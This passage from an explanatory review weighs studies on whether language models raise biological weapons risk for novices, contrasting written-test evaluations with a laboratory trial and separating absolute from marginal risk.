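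By contrast, Peppin and colleagues concluded from the studies available in 2024 that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk. Others who think assessments overstate the danger stress the obstacles that written tests leave out. Ho and Berg discuss two of these, hands-on laboratory skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They consider both objections valid but not decisive, because expert virologists don't consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have laboratory access. They conclude that the tests companies used in 2025 gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out.

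The laboratory trial gives some support to each position. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, because it requires careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, which fits Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn more of this work from descriptions than sceptics assume. These novices had no language model, however, so the result suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn than expected, but not that models make them accessible.

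Much of the disagreement is therefore about which risk to measure. Brent and McKelvey's evidence on what a model can explain is closer to a measure of absolute risk, while the trial came closer to measuring marginal risk by comparing people with and without models.

Neither study shows how much an open model helps someone with the whole process. Brent and McKelvey tested written guidance, while Hong and colleagues gave participants a stocked laboratory and didn't ask them to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with better tools, a warning especially relevant to open-weight models.
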